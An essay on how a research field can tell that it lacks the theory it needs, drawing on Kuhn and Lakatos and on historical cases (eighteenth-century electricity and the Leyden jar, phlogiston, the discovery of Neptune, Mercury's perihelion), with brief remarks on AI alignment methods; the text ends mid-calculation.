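# How a research field can detect that it lacks the theory it needs

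## What it means for a field to lack a theory

A scientific or engineering field can publish results, train students and build things that work without having a theory that tells its members when those results will hold. Doctors, metalworkers and calendar makers did so for centuries. The gap often does no harm until a method that has always worked fails on a new kind of case. Much of the vocabulary for discussing whether people inside a field can see the gap before that happens comes from the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), and from one of his critics, the philosopher Imre Lakatos. The question has lately become practical in AI alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, because people there have to rely on their methods in situations where nobody has tried them.

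### Theory, phenomenon, anomaly, auxiliary assumption

A theory is a set of stated assumptions from which one can derive what will happen in cases not yet tried. For example, dough left in a warm kitchen roughly doubles in size within an hour or two. This is a phenomenon, a stable and repeatable pattern that a theory should explain. The usual theory is that yeast is made of living cells that feed on sugars in the dough and give off gas, that they work faster when warm, and that great heat kills them. From these assumptions one can derive that dough in a refrigerator will rise slowly overnight and that dough made with boiled yeast will not rise at all, even if no one has tried either. *Six personas to adopt when framing theoretical research questions in biology*, a guide for scientists who build models, similarly describes their work as connecting patterns to the mechanisms that could generate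 them and finding out under what conditions the connection holds.

Now suppose that one batch sits in a warm kitchen all afternoon and stays flat. This is an anomaly, a result that the accepted ideas of a field say should not occur. No sensible baker gives up the theory of yeast over it. She suspects that the packet was old, that the thermometer was off, or that she put in the salt twice. Her prediction had rested on all these points as well as on the theory. They are auxiliary assumptions: claims about instruments, conditions or background facts that one needs in order to derive a prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* sets out the logic. Write T for the theory, A for all the auxiliary assumptions and O for the expected observation:

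1. If T and A are both true, then O.
2. O did not happen.
3. So T and A are not both true.

The baker cannot determine by logic alone whether the yeast packet or the biology is at fault, so she needs some other reason to blame one rather than the other.

A result is an anomaly only if accepted ideas rule it out. A field without such ideas therefore can't have anomalies, even if its researchers are often surprised by their results.

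### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

"This field has no theory" can mean at least four things.

Lacking a theory can mean having none at all. In *The Route to Normal Science*, Kuhn describes how people gather facts in this condition. Every fact that might bear on the subject seems equally relevant, so they collect whatever is close at hand. In the seventeenth century, followers of Francis Bacon compiled natural histories that listed heating by mixture, which later proved revealing, alongside the warmth of dung heaps, which remained too complicated to fit into any theory. More recently, *Crisis Ahead*, a review of studies in which people interact with robots, argues that for lack of theory, researchers cannot narrow down the variables worth measuring or make predictions detailed enough to test.

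A field can also lack a theory in the sense that it has too many competing ones. Before Newton, some writers on optics held that light was particles leaving a body, others that it was a change in the medium between body and eye, and others that something went out from the eye. Each school emphasised the observations its own theory explained best, and made ad hoc adjustments for the rest or left them for later. The philosopher Margaret Masterman, in an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), criticised Kuhn for failing to distinguish this condition from having no theory. Unlike a field with no theory, a field with several competing approaches can develop advanced techniques and make real progress within each approach. But the approaches define the subject in conflicting ways, each definition is plainly narrower than the subject itself, and the field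 makes no long-term progress. Masterman put the psychology, social science and information science of her day in this group.

A field can also lack the theory it needs because everyone believes a wrong one. Imagine a baker who thinks that dough rises because warmth expands the air trapped inside it. She correctly predicts that warm dough will rise faster than cold dough and that a loaf will swell in the oven. But warming air from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius expands it by only about 3 per cent, which is far too little to explain why the dough doubles in size. If she never asks how much the dough should rise, she can go on making correct predictions for years without noticing the error.

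The last condition is a working practice with little or no theory behind it. A family recipe that says how long to knead and where to leave the bowl may produce better bread than a biochemist would, but it gives the baker no way to derive what will happen at high altitude or with a different flour. In his essay in the Lakatos and Musgrave volume, Kuhn gives astrology as an example, along with engineering, meteorology and medicine as people practised them until little more than a century before he wrote. The shared theory in these crafts only made the enterprise plausible and gave some rationale for the working rules.

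### Why a wrong theory and a bare practice are hard to see from inside

Researchers who have no theory, or several competing ones, usually know it because they spend their time arguing about it. A wrong theory that they believe is much harder to detect, partly because of how scientists treat failure. In *The Response to Crisis*, another chapter of his book, Kuhn argues that when a researcher cannot make theory and observation agree, colleagues blame the researcher's ability rather than the theory. Counting unexplained results doesn't help either, because every theory that supports research has some.

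Patience with those results is often correct, too. For sixty years after Newton's calculation, the predicted motion of the moon's perigee (its closest point to the earth) was only half of what astronomers observed. A few people proposed changing the law of gravitation. In 1750 the mathematician Alexis Clairaut showed that the law was fine and that the error was in the mathematics used to apply it. An astronomer in 1740 who took the discrepancy as proof that the field lacked the right theory would have been wrong and would have had no obvious way of knowing it.

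Schindler argues in *Normal Science* that ordinary standards of evidence justify commitment to a theory with a record of success and no better rival, and that Kuhn thought so too. He is replying to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should try to refute their theories and who saw Kuhn's normal scientist as a victim of indoctrination. If Schindler is right, as the case of the moon's perigee suggests, a wrong theory is harder to detect, because reasonable scientists with good evidence can hold one without showing the closed-mindedness that might have given it away, and to them it looks much like a right one.

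Practitioners who have rules but no theory learn little from their failures. Kuhn's essay compares the astronomer with the astrologer. When an astronomer's prediction failed, he could check old observations, make new measurements or adjust the geometry, each of which was a definite research problem. Astrologers admitted that their predictions failed too, and reasonably pointed out that the tables of planetary positions were poor and that few people knew the moment of their birth. But with so many possible sources of error, most of them beyond the astrologer's reach, he could not learn from any single failure what to change. Kuhn adds that no practitioner of such crafts thought the rules were good enough to prevent failure, and that all of them wanted a better theory. They knew in a general way that something was missing, but could not tell which of their rules would fail, or where.

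In 1970, Masterman described a variant between these two conditions. Researchers may settle into a shared routine because they are copying one another, without anyone having checked that the founding idea fits the subject. From outside, this looks like a mature science. She thought it was common in the newer sciences, especially where computers could lend "a spurious impression of genuine scientific efficiency".

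### Kuhn's stages and the symptoms of crisis

Kuhn describes the development of a science in terms of paradigms. A paradigm is the set of achievements, concepts, methods and standards that a research community shares. Before a field has its first paradigm, it is pre-paradigmatic: schools compete, and every author starts again from the foundations. Eventually one school produces an achievement striking enough to draw people away from the others and open enough to leave them plenty to do. The field then begins normal science, which Kuhn compares to solving puzzles. Researchers take the foundations for granted, expect their problems to have solutions, and work at a level of detail that nobody would attempt while the foundations were in dispute.

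Crisis is the period when a field loses confidence in a paradigm it already has. It tends to begin when an anomaly resists the best people for a long time, blocks some application that matters, or strikes at a basic principle. Attempts to fix it multiply. Each fix works partly, no two are quite alike, and after a while practitioners disagree about what the paradigm even is. Kuhn lists the symptoms:

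- competing versions of the theory proliferate;
- researchers become willing to try anything;
- they express their discontent openly;
- they turn to philosophy, and debate the fundamentals of the field.

In the months before Werner Heisenberg's paper on matrix mechanics, the physicist Wolfgang Pauli was openly discontented with his field. He wrote to a friend that physics was terribly confused and that he wished he had been a film comedian. Less than five months later, Heisenberg's work had given him back his "hope and joy in life".

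These symptoms can be absent when they should be present. Kuhn says that explicit recognition of breakdown is extremely rare, and that Thomas Young published his first accounts of the wave theory of light when the crisis in optics was still almost unnoticeable. The symptoms can also be present when the theory is sound. Some crises end because ordinary research solves the problem, others because the field shelves it for a later generation with better tools, and only some end with a new paradigm. Kuhn's whole scheme is also contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* reports that scholars dispute whether any revolution in his strict sense has ever happened. His stages are best treated as a vocabulary for describing fields, which may not pass from one stage to the next.

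The list is also hard to use as a diagnosis because a pre-paradigmatic field shows most of the same symptoms. It too has rival versions, open argument and an interest in philosophy, since in both conditions researchers lack agreed rules about what counts as a good problem or a solution. Kuhn says that research in a crisis closely resembles pre-paradigmatic research, except that the area of disagreement is smaller and more clearly defined. Physicists in a crisis can say which calculation fails, by how much, and what they all believed before it failed. Members of a pre-paradigmatic field will disagree about what went wrong, and may not agree that anything did. The two also need different remedies, because a field in crisis already has a precise failure to work on, while a pre-paradigmatic field must first find a problem whose solution everyone would recognise.

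### Lakatos's test

Kuhn describes what scientists do when a theory is in trouble, while Lakatos wanted a standard for whether they are right to do it. He accepted that any theory can survive any result if its defenders adjust enough auxiliary assumptions, so he judged the adjustments. He applied his standard to research programmes. A research programme is a series of theories that share a hard core, which researchers refuse to give up, and differ in a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions around it. In his chapter in Lakatos and Musgrave, each theory in the series modifies the last to accommodate some anomaly while keeping the content that still held. The series is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some previously unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if some of those predictions also come true. A programme advances when it is both, and otherwise it degenerates.

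The baker who believes that expanding air makes dough rise might find that her dough has risen overnight in a refrigerator, and say that the refrigerator must have broken down for a few hours. If she stops there, she has explained away the failure and learned nothing. But if she adds that a recording thermometer on the shelf will show a warm spell every time the dough rises, she has made a new prediction, and her programme has taken a theoretical step forward. If the thermometer then shows four degrees all night and the dough has risen anyway, that step has failed empirically.

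In the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) gave the return of Halley's comet as his favourite example of a scientific success. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to calculate that the comet would return some seven decades later, and it did. (Lakatos says Halley predicted the return "to the minute", which is far too generous. Halley gave an approximate date and relied on records of earlier appearances.) The prediction impressed Lakatos because it was risky. A risky prediction is one that would probably fail if the theory behind it were false, and no rival account of comets gave any reason to expect this one to return at the predicted time. The psychologist Paul Meehl later complained that his own field hardly ever made such predictions. Lakatos's example of a degenerating theory was Marxism, which predicted that the first socialist revolution would occur in the most industrially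 developed society. When it occurred in Russia instead, Marxists explained why after the fact.

Lakatos's test has two limits for a field that wants to examine itself. First, it doesn't give a quick answer. Lakatos allowed that a young programme may need decades before its predictions start to come true, and that a researcher may honestly stay with a degenerating programme and try to revive it. Second, he held that there is "no refutation without a better theory", much as Kuhn held that scientists drop one paradigm only by taking up another. Read strictly, this means that a field with one poor theory and no rival could not refute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that Lakatos meant to forbid giving up a hopeless programme in such a case, and his treatment of Marxism supports the doubt. A field can at least treat degeneration as a warning before it has a replacement.

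The other limit is that the test applies only to theories. A practice with no theory behind it, such as a family recipe, makes no series of predictions that could advance or degenerate, so one has to look for other signals.

### Adequate for which job?

Not every field needs a deep and true theory. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics, although Einstein's has replaced it in physics, and surveyors can work with an astronomy that puts the earth at the centre. A theory is adequate or inadequate for a stated job. Newton's mechanics predicts well when (v/c)² is much smaller than 1, where v is the speed of the bodies involved and c is the speed of light. For a car on a motorway the figure is about 10⁻¹⁴, so the relativistic correction is negligible. We know this boundary from Einstein's theory. Engineers before 1905 had only a long record of success at low speeds, and they could not tell from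 it where that success would end.

A field has to state beforehand what job a theory should do, rather than claim the theory only for cases in which people have already tested it. Kuhn saw two problems with the narrower claim. Any theory that ever worked for anything would be safe from criticism, because its defenders could withdraw it from wherever it failed. Researchers would also lose the right to rely on it in any new area or at any finer precision, which is most of what they wanted it for. If the job includes untested cases, success on tested ones cannot by itself show that the theory is adequate.

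AI alignment deals largely with untried cases. Before releasing a system, developers want to know whether it will do what they and its users intend in circumstances that differ from those of its training and testing, and whether it will still do so when it is more capable than any earlier system. They have three main kinds of method. In training on feedback, people, or other models standing in for them, score a model's outputs, and the training process makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Interpretability researchers study a neural network's internal computation to explain its behaviour. In behavioural evaluation, testers put a model into chosen situations and record what it does. Each method produces repeatable results on the cases researchers have tried. It is much less clear what justifies extending those results to other cases, and researchers disagree over whether this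 makes alignment a pre-paradigmatic field.

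## Electricity before Franklin: rival schools and an unexplained shock

In the first half of the eighteenth century, a glass tube and a dry cloth were enough to do research on electricity. A rubbed tube picked up feathers and gold leaf, crackled near a finger and glowed in the dark. By the 1740s the experimenters, who called themselves electricians, also had machines that spun a glass globe against a cushion and gave much stronger sparks. Most of them read each other's work, but according to Kuhn's *The Route to Normal Science*, nearly every leading electrician had his own idea of what electricity was, and their theories were only loosely alike. Kuhn uses the electricians as a main example of a field without a paradigm.

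### Attraction, repulsion or conduction

An electrified body can attract things, repel them, or pass its electricity on to something else. Electricians disagreed about which of these effects were basic and which were by-products.

Electricians who followed seventeenth-century practice started from attraction and from producing electricity by rubbing. When chaff flew to a rubbed rod and then jumped off, they explained the jump as a mechanical rebound. Almost none of the early natural histories of electricity mention this jump. These electricians also put off studying conduction for as long as they could, although the English experimenter Stephen Gray had discovered it in 1729. Gauvin recounts in *Sparks and Lightning* that Gray and his friend Granville Wheler carried electricity along more than 650 feet of line hung from silk cords.

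A smaller number of electricians thought attraction and repulsion were equally basic, but they could explain only the simplest cases of conduction. Others began with conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid that ran through some materials, rather than a vapour that came out of rubbed ones. They had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion.

The French chemist Charles Du Fay had good evidence that repulsion was more than a bounce. In *A Letter from Mons. Du Fay*, written in December 1733, he described how gold leaf flew to an electrified tube, picked up electricity from it, and then stayed away, hanging in the air, which a mere bounce would not explain. If the leaf touched another body, it lost its electricity and the tube attracted it again. Du Fay also found two kinds of electricity, which he called vitreous (the kind in glass and wool) and resinous (the kind in amber and silk).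 Bodies with the same kind repelled each other, and bodies with different kinds attracted. He thought these principles explained much of what he called the "caprices" of electrical experiments.

Du Fay's discovery of the two electricities did not unite the field. The Victorian historian Whewell, in *Laws of Electric Phenomena*, thought it drew less attention than it deserved. Six years after Du Fay's letter, Desaguliers, in *Some Things concerning Electricity*, was still trying to establish "general Principles" of his own.

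Electricians could still correct one another. Gray had claimed that bodies attract more or less according to their colour. Du Fay hung up nine silk ribbons of different colours, brought the tube near, and saw it attract the black one first and the red one last, which seemed to confirm the claim. But when he warmed the ribbons, the tube no longer attracted the black and white ones more strongly, and when he wetted them, it attracted all of them equally. He also projected the colours of a prism onto white gauze and found no difference between them. He concluded that the substances in the dyes had caused the differences. Both men accepted the same kind of evidence on this narrow question, even though electricians did not agree on what a theory of electricity had to explain.

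In 1745 the French electrician Jean-Antoine Nollet proposed that electrified bodies give off jets of electrical fluid while other jets flow towards them. He thought the inflowing jets carried light objects towards the body and the outflowing jets drove them away. According to Gauvin, Nollet's theory won wider agreement than any earlier theory of electricity and kept it until 1752. During those years electricians all over Europe were giving themselves shocks that the theory could not explain.

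### A jar that broke the rule

The shocks came from the Leyden jar, the first device that could store a large amount of electricity. Several people tried to build one and failed because they followed the generally sound rule of insulating whatever they wanted to charge. Electricians had drawn this rule from Du Fay's finding that he could electrify any body, even ice or a burning coal, by standing it on dry glass and bringing a rubbed tube near. They reasoned that electricity put into a body touching a conductor would escape through it.

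Ewald Jürgen von Kleist, a cathedral official in Pomerania, wanted larger sparks and believed that a heavier electrified body would give them. *República das Letras, Academias e Sociedades Científicas no século XVIII* (Jardim and Guerra, 2017) describes how he ran a wire from his machine into an insulated vessel of water and got nothing. In October 1745 he tried a small medicine bottle with a nail through the cork, which he held in his hand. Chemistry World's *The shocking start to the electrical age* relates that he walked sixty paces around the room with the nail still glowing, and that when he touched the nail with a finger, the shock stunned his arm and shoulder.

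Kleist wrote to scholars in Berlin, Halle, Leipzig and Gdansk, and none of them could reproduce the effect. Linda Hall Library's *Ewald Jurgen von Kleist* attributes this to his letters, which omitted the need to hold the bottle because he did not know it mattered. Jardim and Guerra, however, report that he was surprised to notice that his apparatus worked only in his hand. Either way, his readers did not learn which part of the procedure was essential.

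In Leiden, the physicist Pieter van Musschenbroek and his colleague Jean Allamand also insulated their jar and also failed. Andreas Cunaeus, a friend who often visited the laboratory, was no specialist and had never heard of the rule, so he held the jar when he tried the experiment, and it worked. When Musschenbroek repeated the experiment, he thought he was "done for". He also insisted that the glass had to be German, according to Linda Hall Library's *Pieter van Musschenbroek*. Where the glass came from didn't matter, but he had no theory from which to work that out.

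In modern terms, the jar works as follows.

1. The machine sends charge down the wire into the water.
2. This charge acts through the glass and repels charge of the same kind on the outside. If someone standing on the ground is holding the jar, the repelled charge escapes through the hand and body, and leaves the outer surface with the opposite charge.
3. The opposite charge outside attracts the charge in the water and partly cancels its repulsion of new arrivals, so the same machine can push in far more.
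4. When the person touches the wire with the other hand, the two charges meet through the arms and chest.

On a dry glass stand the charge in step 2 has nowhere to go, so the water takes only a little charge. If we treat the jar as a thin glass sphere of radius R and wall thickness d, a conducting layer around the outside multiplies the charge the jar can take by roughly κR/d, where κ measures how strongly glass responds to an electric field and is about 5. For a radius of 5 cm and a wall of 2 mm, the factor is about 125.

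Du Fay's rule therefore worked for a single conductor but failed for two conductors with glass between them. The electricians had learned it from many successes, none of which involved that arrangement, and they could not derive where it would fail. Because the rule was one of the few beliefs that most of them shared, the jar was an anomaly even though the field had no common theory.

Researchers soon had a device, the Leyden jar, whose powerful shock they could not explain. Nollet sent it through 180 soldiers at once to entertain the king. His theory did little to explain the jar, especially since he thought electrical fluid could pass through glass, which makes it hard to see how a glass jar could hold any. The idea of bottling a fluid had prompted some of the first attempts to make the device, but *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, another chapter of Kuhn's book, points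 out that this idea was also wrong, because the jar doesn't really store the fluid.

### Franklin's bookkeeping

Benjamin Franklin, then a printer in Philadelphia, began sending letters about the jar to London in 1747. He supposed that every body normally contains a certain amount of a single electrical fluid. Rubbing only moves the fluid between bodies, leaving one with more than its normal share, which he called plus, and the other with less, which he called minus.

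In *Experiments and Observations on Electricity, Made at Philadelphia in America*, Franklin applied this to the jar with made-up numbers. The inside and outside each start with 20 units. Each stroke of the rubbed tube puts one unit in at the top and drives one out at the bottom, so a charged jar holds exactly as much fluid as an uncharged one. After the first stroke the jar has 21 units inside and 19 outside. After ten it has 30 and 10, or +10 and −10 relative to the normal amount. After twenty it has 40 and 0, and charging stops because nothing is left outside to drive out.

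Several results follow from this that the idea of a bottle full of fluid would not lead one to expect, and Franklin reported all of them:

- A jar standing on wax will not charge, because nothing can leave the outside.
- A jar with a wire joining its hook to its outer surface will not charge either, because the fluid only goes round.
- If several jars hang in a chain, with the last one connected to the floor, the fluid driven out of each jar charges the next, and all of them charge about equally.
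- A man standing on wax who holds the jar and touches its hook gets a violent shock, but has no extra electricity afterwards.

Franklin's letters present theory and experiments together, so it is hard to tell which results he predicted and which he explained afterwards. In one case he plainly expected a different result. He and his friends had believed electricity was crowded into the water, so they charged a jar, poured the water into a second bottle and tested that bottle for a shock, but got none. When they refilled the first jar with fresh water from a teapot, it gave the shock. They then got the same effect from a flat pane of window glass between two sheets of lead, so neither the water nor the shape of the bottle was essential.

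Franklin's most famous prediction was about lightning. In 1750 he proposed putting a man in a sentry box on a high tower, on an insulated stand, with a pointed iron rod rising 20 or 30 feet above him. If storm clouds were electrified, the rod would give sparks. Experimenters in Paris drew sparks from such a rod in May 1752. Priestley, in *The History and Present State of Electricity*, dates Franklin's success with a kite to the following month, before Franklin had heard the news from France. From then on Franklin's system displaced Nollet's. The prediction was risky, but its success showed mainly that storm clouds carry electricity, which a follower of Nollet could also accept. The less spectacular experiments with the jar were better evidence for the bookkeeping.

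### What Franklin could not explain

Franklin admitted the gaps in his theory. He could "by no means comprehend" how a surplus and a shortage of electricity could exist on opposite sides of a thin piece of glass without evening out. He also admitted that his explanation of why sharp points draw off electricity so well had seemed better before he wrote it down, but he left it in so that some reader might find the fault and do better.

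The most important gap in the theory concerned repulsion, which Franklin attributed to surplus fluid that formed an atmosphere around each charged body. But when he drew fluid out of an iron ball and a piece of cork that hung against it, the two repelled each other just as strongly as when he had added some. Neither had a surplus, so his theory did not explain why they repelled each other. He wrote that the result surprised him and that he had no satisfactory explanation.

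The German physicist Franz Aepinus repaired this in 1759 with one new assumption. In modern notation, let q be the amount of fluid in a body and m its amount of ordinary matter, in units chosen so that q = m when the body is neutral. Franklin held that fluid repels fluid and that fluid and matter attract. At a fixed distance, the force between two bodies is then proportional to

q₁q₂ − q₁m₂ − m₁q₂,

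where a positive result means repulsion. If both bodies have lost all their fluid, every term is zero and they should ignore each other. Two neutral bodies should attract strongly, which they don't. Franklin also believed that ordinary matter attracts ordinary matter, which makes both results worse. Aepinus assumed instead that matter deprived of its fluid repels other such matter. This adds m₁m₂, and the sum becomes

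(q₁ − m₁)(q₂ − m₂).

Two bodies now repel each other when both have a surplus or both have a shortage, attract each other when one has a surplus and the other a shortage, and exert no force on each other when both are neutral. Whewell counted Aepinus's attempt to make the subject mathematically precise among the most important steps towards a theory of electricity. But most electricians had adopted Franklin's theory before Aepinus's work, when the repulsion of negative bodies was still unexplained.

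### When rivalry is a sign of missing theory

The later history of electricity shows that a field can have rival theories without lacking the one it needs. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that there were two electrical fluids rather than one. Electricians argued for years about whether he was right, though they soon agreed that no experiment could decide it. A body at +10 behaves the same way whether it has ten extra units of a single fluid or a surplus of one of two opposite fluids. Whewell likewise judged that a single-fluid theory could be made to give the same results as a two-fluid theory. Both sides used the same facts and made the same predictions, and the dispute did not disrupt research.

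A field can have rival schools without being in disarray. Quantum mechanics is one of the most successful theories in physics, yet physicists today disagree over whether measurement collapses a particle's wave function, whether the world splits into branches, or whether a hidden wave guides particles along definite paths. They still calculate the same probabilities for the experiments they can do.

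Counting rival schools can also make a field appear to have the theory it needs when it does not. In 1750, many researchers supported Nollet's theory of electricity, but it could not explain the shock from the Leyden jar, the most striking electrical effect anyone had produced.

The rivalry of the 1730s was different because the schools disagreed about what a theory of electricity had to explain. An electrician who classed repulsion as rebounding could treat the behaviour of Du Fay's gold leaf as mechanical rather than electrical. One who had postponed conduction did not count his failure to explain it against his theory. Each school could succeed by its own standard, and no experiment could count against all of them. Disagreement over which effects are basic and what counts as a result does suggest that a theory is missing, and researchers can look for such disagreement among the rival programmes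 in AI alignment.

The case is slightly less tidy than Kuhn made it. *The Route to Normal Science* concedes that tying a long episode to one name simplifies it, and *Fluids and forces in eighteenth-century electricity* (2002) reports that historians' understanding of the period has changed significantly since he wrote. The colour experiments also show that electricians had some common standards, so the signal is a matter of degree.

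Electricians noticed some of the gaps in their understanding. In 1746 a London pamphlet, *A philosophical enquiry into the properties of electricity*, advertised on its title page a "confutation of the solutions which have been hitherto given". The editor of Franklin's letters complained in 1751 that people had begun blaming electricity for earthquakes because they knew of no other possible cause. In 1767 Priestley devoted a whole part of his history of electricity to "Desiderata", the things electricians still needed to find out.

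The electricians seem to have been much less aware that their working rules had limits. Du Fay saw the irregularities in 1733, but he thought he had found the principle behind most of them. Even when Kleist's correspondents, who were competent, could not repeat a simple experiment, the electricians did not question the rule about insulation. In Leiden, a visitor who had never learned the rule broke it.

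## Burnt metals, Uranus and Mercury: what an anomaly can show

The electricians of the 1740s shared so few beliefs that hardly any result could contradict them. Chemists in the 1770s and astronomers in the 1840s had theories that most of their colleagues accepted, so they could recognise an anomaly, but it was much harder to know what it meant. Metals gained weight when burnt, which turned out to be a sign that the accepted theory of burning was wrong. Uranus strayed from its predicted path because of an undiscovered planet, so the accepted theory of gravitation survived. When Mercury's orbit was found to turn slightly faster than predicted, astronomers looked for yet another planet, but this time the theory of gravitation was wrong.

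### Metals that gained weight

Tin or lead heated in air for long enough turns into a dull powder, which eighteenth-century chemists called a calx. The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl held that everything that burns contains a substance called phlogiston and gives it off in burning. He thought a metal also gives off phlogiston when it turns to calx, so a metal was calx plus phlogiston. He supported this with experiments in which he stirred fat or resin into the ash on melted tin and the ash became tin again. He argued that the fat or resin had supplied the missing phlogiston. Blumenthal and Ladyman (2017), in *The development of problems within the phlogiston theories, 1766–1791*, attribute the theory's wide acceptance to such successes and to the lack of an adequate rival.

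But a calx weighs more than the metal it came from. In modern figures, 100 grams of tin make about 127 grams of calx. Chemists had known of such gains for more than a century. One of Stahl's explanations was that a calx is denser than the metal, although Robert Boyle had already found that it is less dense. Chemists could put off explaining the gain while they knew of it only in some metals. In 1772 the French chemist Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau showed that metals in general gain weight when they turn to calx.

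Less than a year later, as *The Response to Crisis* recounts, Antoine Lavoisier deposited a sealed note with the French Academy. He had found that sulphur and phosphorus also gain weight when they burn, and he suspected that the extra weight came from the air. In 1774 he heated tin in a sealed glass vessel. Heating did not change the total weight of the vessel and its contents, which rose only when he opened it and air rushed in. The tin had therefore combined with something from the air inside the vessel, not with particles of fire passing through the glass, as Boyle had thought.

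Some chemists replied that phlogiston has negative weight, so that a metal gets heavier by losing it. When the chemist Chardenon proposed in 1764 that phlogiston is inherently light, a critic told him that every astronomer and physicist who believed in universal gravitation would oppose him. Guyton de Morveau tried to avoid this objection in *Dissertation sur le phlogistique*, where he described a balance with equal lead cubes in both pans and a small strip of cork added to one of them. In air the cork makes its pan sink, but under water it makes the pan rise, so adding matter can make something lighter. He reasoned that if phlogiston is lighter than air, a metal that contains it should weigh less than the calx.

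This explanation fails because the buoyancy of air is far too small. Air can lift a body only by the weight of the air it displaces. A hundred grams of tin takes up about 14 cubic centimetres and displaces about 0.017 grams of air. Guyton had to explain a gain of 27 grams, some 1,600 times as much. His idea also implied that the gain should vanish if one weighed the metal and the calx in a vacuum.

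*The Hidden History of Phlogiston* points out that few people ever entertained negative weight. A more reasonable reply was that a metal gives off phlogiston and also absorbs something heavier from the air. This accounted for the added weight but left less for phlogiston to explain. In 1774 Joseph Priestley focused sunlight on calx of mercury in a glass that otherwise held only mercury. He recovered the metal, along with a new kind of air that we call oxygen. According to the theory, the calx needed phlogiston to become metal again, but nothing in the glass could have supplied it. Priestley kept the theory and named the gas "dephlogisticated air".

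Other chemists kept it too, but in versions that contradicted one another:

| Chemist | What phlogiston was | What happened when a metal became a calx |
|---|---|---|
| Macquer, 1778 | The matter of light | The metal absorbed air |
| Kirwan, 1782–84 | Hydrogen | The metal's hydrogen joined with oxygen to make carbon dioxide, which stayed in the calx |
| Cavendish, 1784 | An ingredient of hydrogen, the other being water | The metal lost some phlogiston and gained water |
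| Gren, until 1790 | A substance with negative weight | The metal lost phlogiston and absorbed no air |

Stahl had taught that air full of phlogiston puts out a flame, but Kirwan took phlogiston to be a highly inflammable gas. The nineteenth-century historian Hermann Kopp called the period one of "true anarchy". Blumenthal and Ladyman conclude that the late versions of the theory reliably shared only the word "phlogiston".

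Lavoisier proposed instead that a burning metal takes up part of the air and gives off nothing that has weight. In a memoir reproduced in *Elements and Atoms*, he stated that a burning body gains weight exactly in proportion to the air it uses up, which anyone with a good balance could check. In the first version of his *Memoir on the Nature of the Principle which Combines with Metals*, read in 1775, he wrongly thought that metals absorbed common air. By the time the Academy published the memoir in 1778, he had realised that they absorb only one component of it. He went on believing, also wrongly, that every acid contains oxygen. But these were definite claims, which other chemists could test and correct without giving up his account of burning. The Irish chemist Richard Kirwan, who had defended phlogiston for a decade, could not show by experiment that metals contain hydrogen, and in 1791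 he wrote that he was giving up the phlogiston theory.

### Uranus and the eighth planet

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Astronomers then found that earlier observers had recorded it many times as a star, which gave them positions going back to 1690. No orbit calculated from Newton's theory fitted both the old observations and the new ones. Alexis Bouvard, who compiled the tables of its motion, blamed the old observations, but within a few years new observations did not match his tables either. Other astronomers suggested that a comet had struck Uranus, that a thin medium was slowing it, that it had a massive unseen moon, that gravity followed a different law so far from the sun, or that there was another planet.

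Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge both kept Newton's law and worked out where another planet would have to be. On 31 August 1846 Le Verrier presented a position for the planet and said it should be large enough to show a disc in a telescope. His letter asking for a search reached Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory on 23 September. That night Galle read out the positions of stars while a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, checked them against a new chart. They found one that was not on the chart, and by the next night it had moved. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (2024) puts Neptune within one degree of Le Verrier's predicted position and ten degrees from an earlier prediction by Adams.

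Le Verrier had the orbit wrong. He put the planet about 36 times as far from the sun as the earth is, when the true figure is 30, and estimated its mass at about twice the true value. The orbit he calculated happened to run close to the real one in the 1840s, so the American mathematician Benjamin Peirce called the discovery a "happy accident" and denied that Neptune had disturbed Uranus. Peirce then calculated Neptune's mass from the motion of its moon, found that a planet of that mass would account for the disturbance, and changed his mind. Peirce's calculation is arguably better evidence than the sighting in Berlin, since Le Verrier knew nothing about a moon when he made his prediction.

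### Mercury and the planet Vulcan

Le Verrier had started working on Mercury before he turned to Uranus. According to Laskar (2017), in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, his 1845 prediction of the start of Mercury's passage across the face of the sun was off by 18 seconds, while the Berlin tables were off by 77 seconds. Sheehan and Misch (2016), in *A special centennial*, write that even this small error shook his confidence so badly that he stopped the printing of his own tables.

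By 1859 he had found the source of the difficulty. Mercury's orbit is an ellipse whose perihelion, the point closest to the sun, slowly moves round. The pull of the other planets should turn it by 527 arc seconds a century (an arc second is 1/3600 of a degree), but the observed turn was 38 arc seconds more. In 1882 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb corrected the excess to 43. PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't* describes the gap as fantastic news for astronomers, because it promised a discovery.

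Le Verrier again looked for unseen matter. A planet as heavy as Mercury, at less than half its distance from the sun, would produce the effect, but he thought people would have noticed such a bright object during eclipses. He preferred a ring of small bodies. Then a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote to say he had seen a small dark spot cross the sun the previous March. Le Verrier went to question him, came away convinced, calculated an orbit and named the planet Vulcan. Another astronomer said he had been watching the sun from Brazil at the same moment and had seen nothing.

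Observers looked for Vulcan at eclipses for nearly fifty years. In 1878 James Watson, in Wyoming, recorded two unfamiliar stars near the sun, and Lewis Swift, in Denver, reported one. After both men corrected their figures, their positions did not match, and Sheehan and Misch think they probably saw no planet. At an eclipse in 1908 Charles Perrine photographed 300 stars around the sun, including some far too faint for the naked eye, and identified every one as a known star.

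Others tried changing the law of gravitation. In 1894 Asaph Hall proposed that gravity weakens with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. Under such a law a perihelion advances by π × 0.00000016 radians each orbit, or about 0.104 arc seconds, which adds up to 43 arc seconds over Mercury's 415 orbits a century. But the shift per orbit doesn't depend on the orbit's size, so the moon's orbit round the earth should also turn faster, by nearly 140 arc seconds a century, but it doesn't.

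The explanation came from Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity in November 1915. In this theory the extra turn per orbit, in radians, is

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the sun, c the speed of light, a half the length of the orbit's long axis, and e a measure of how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury:

1. GM/c² for the sun is 1.477 km, and multiplying it by 6π gives 27.83 km.
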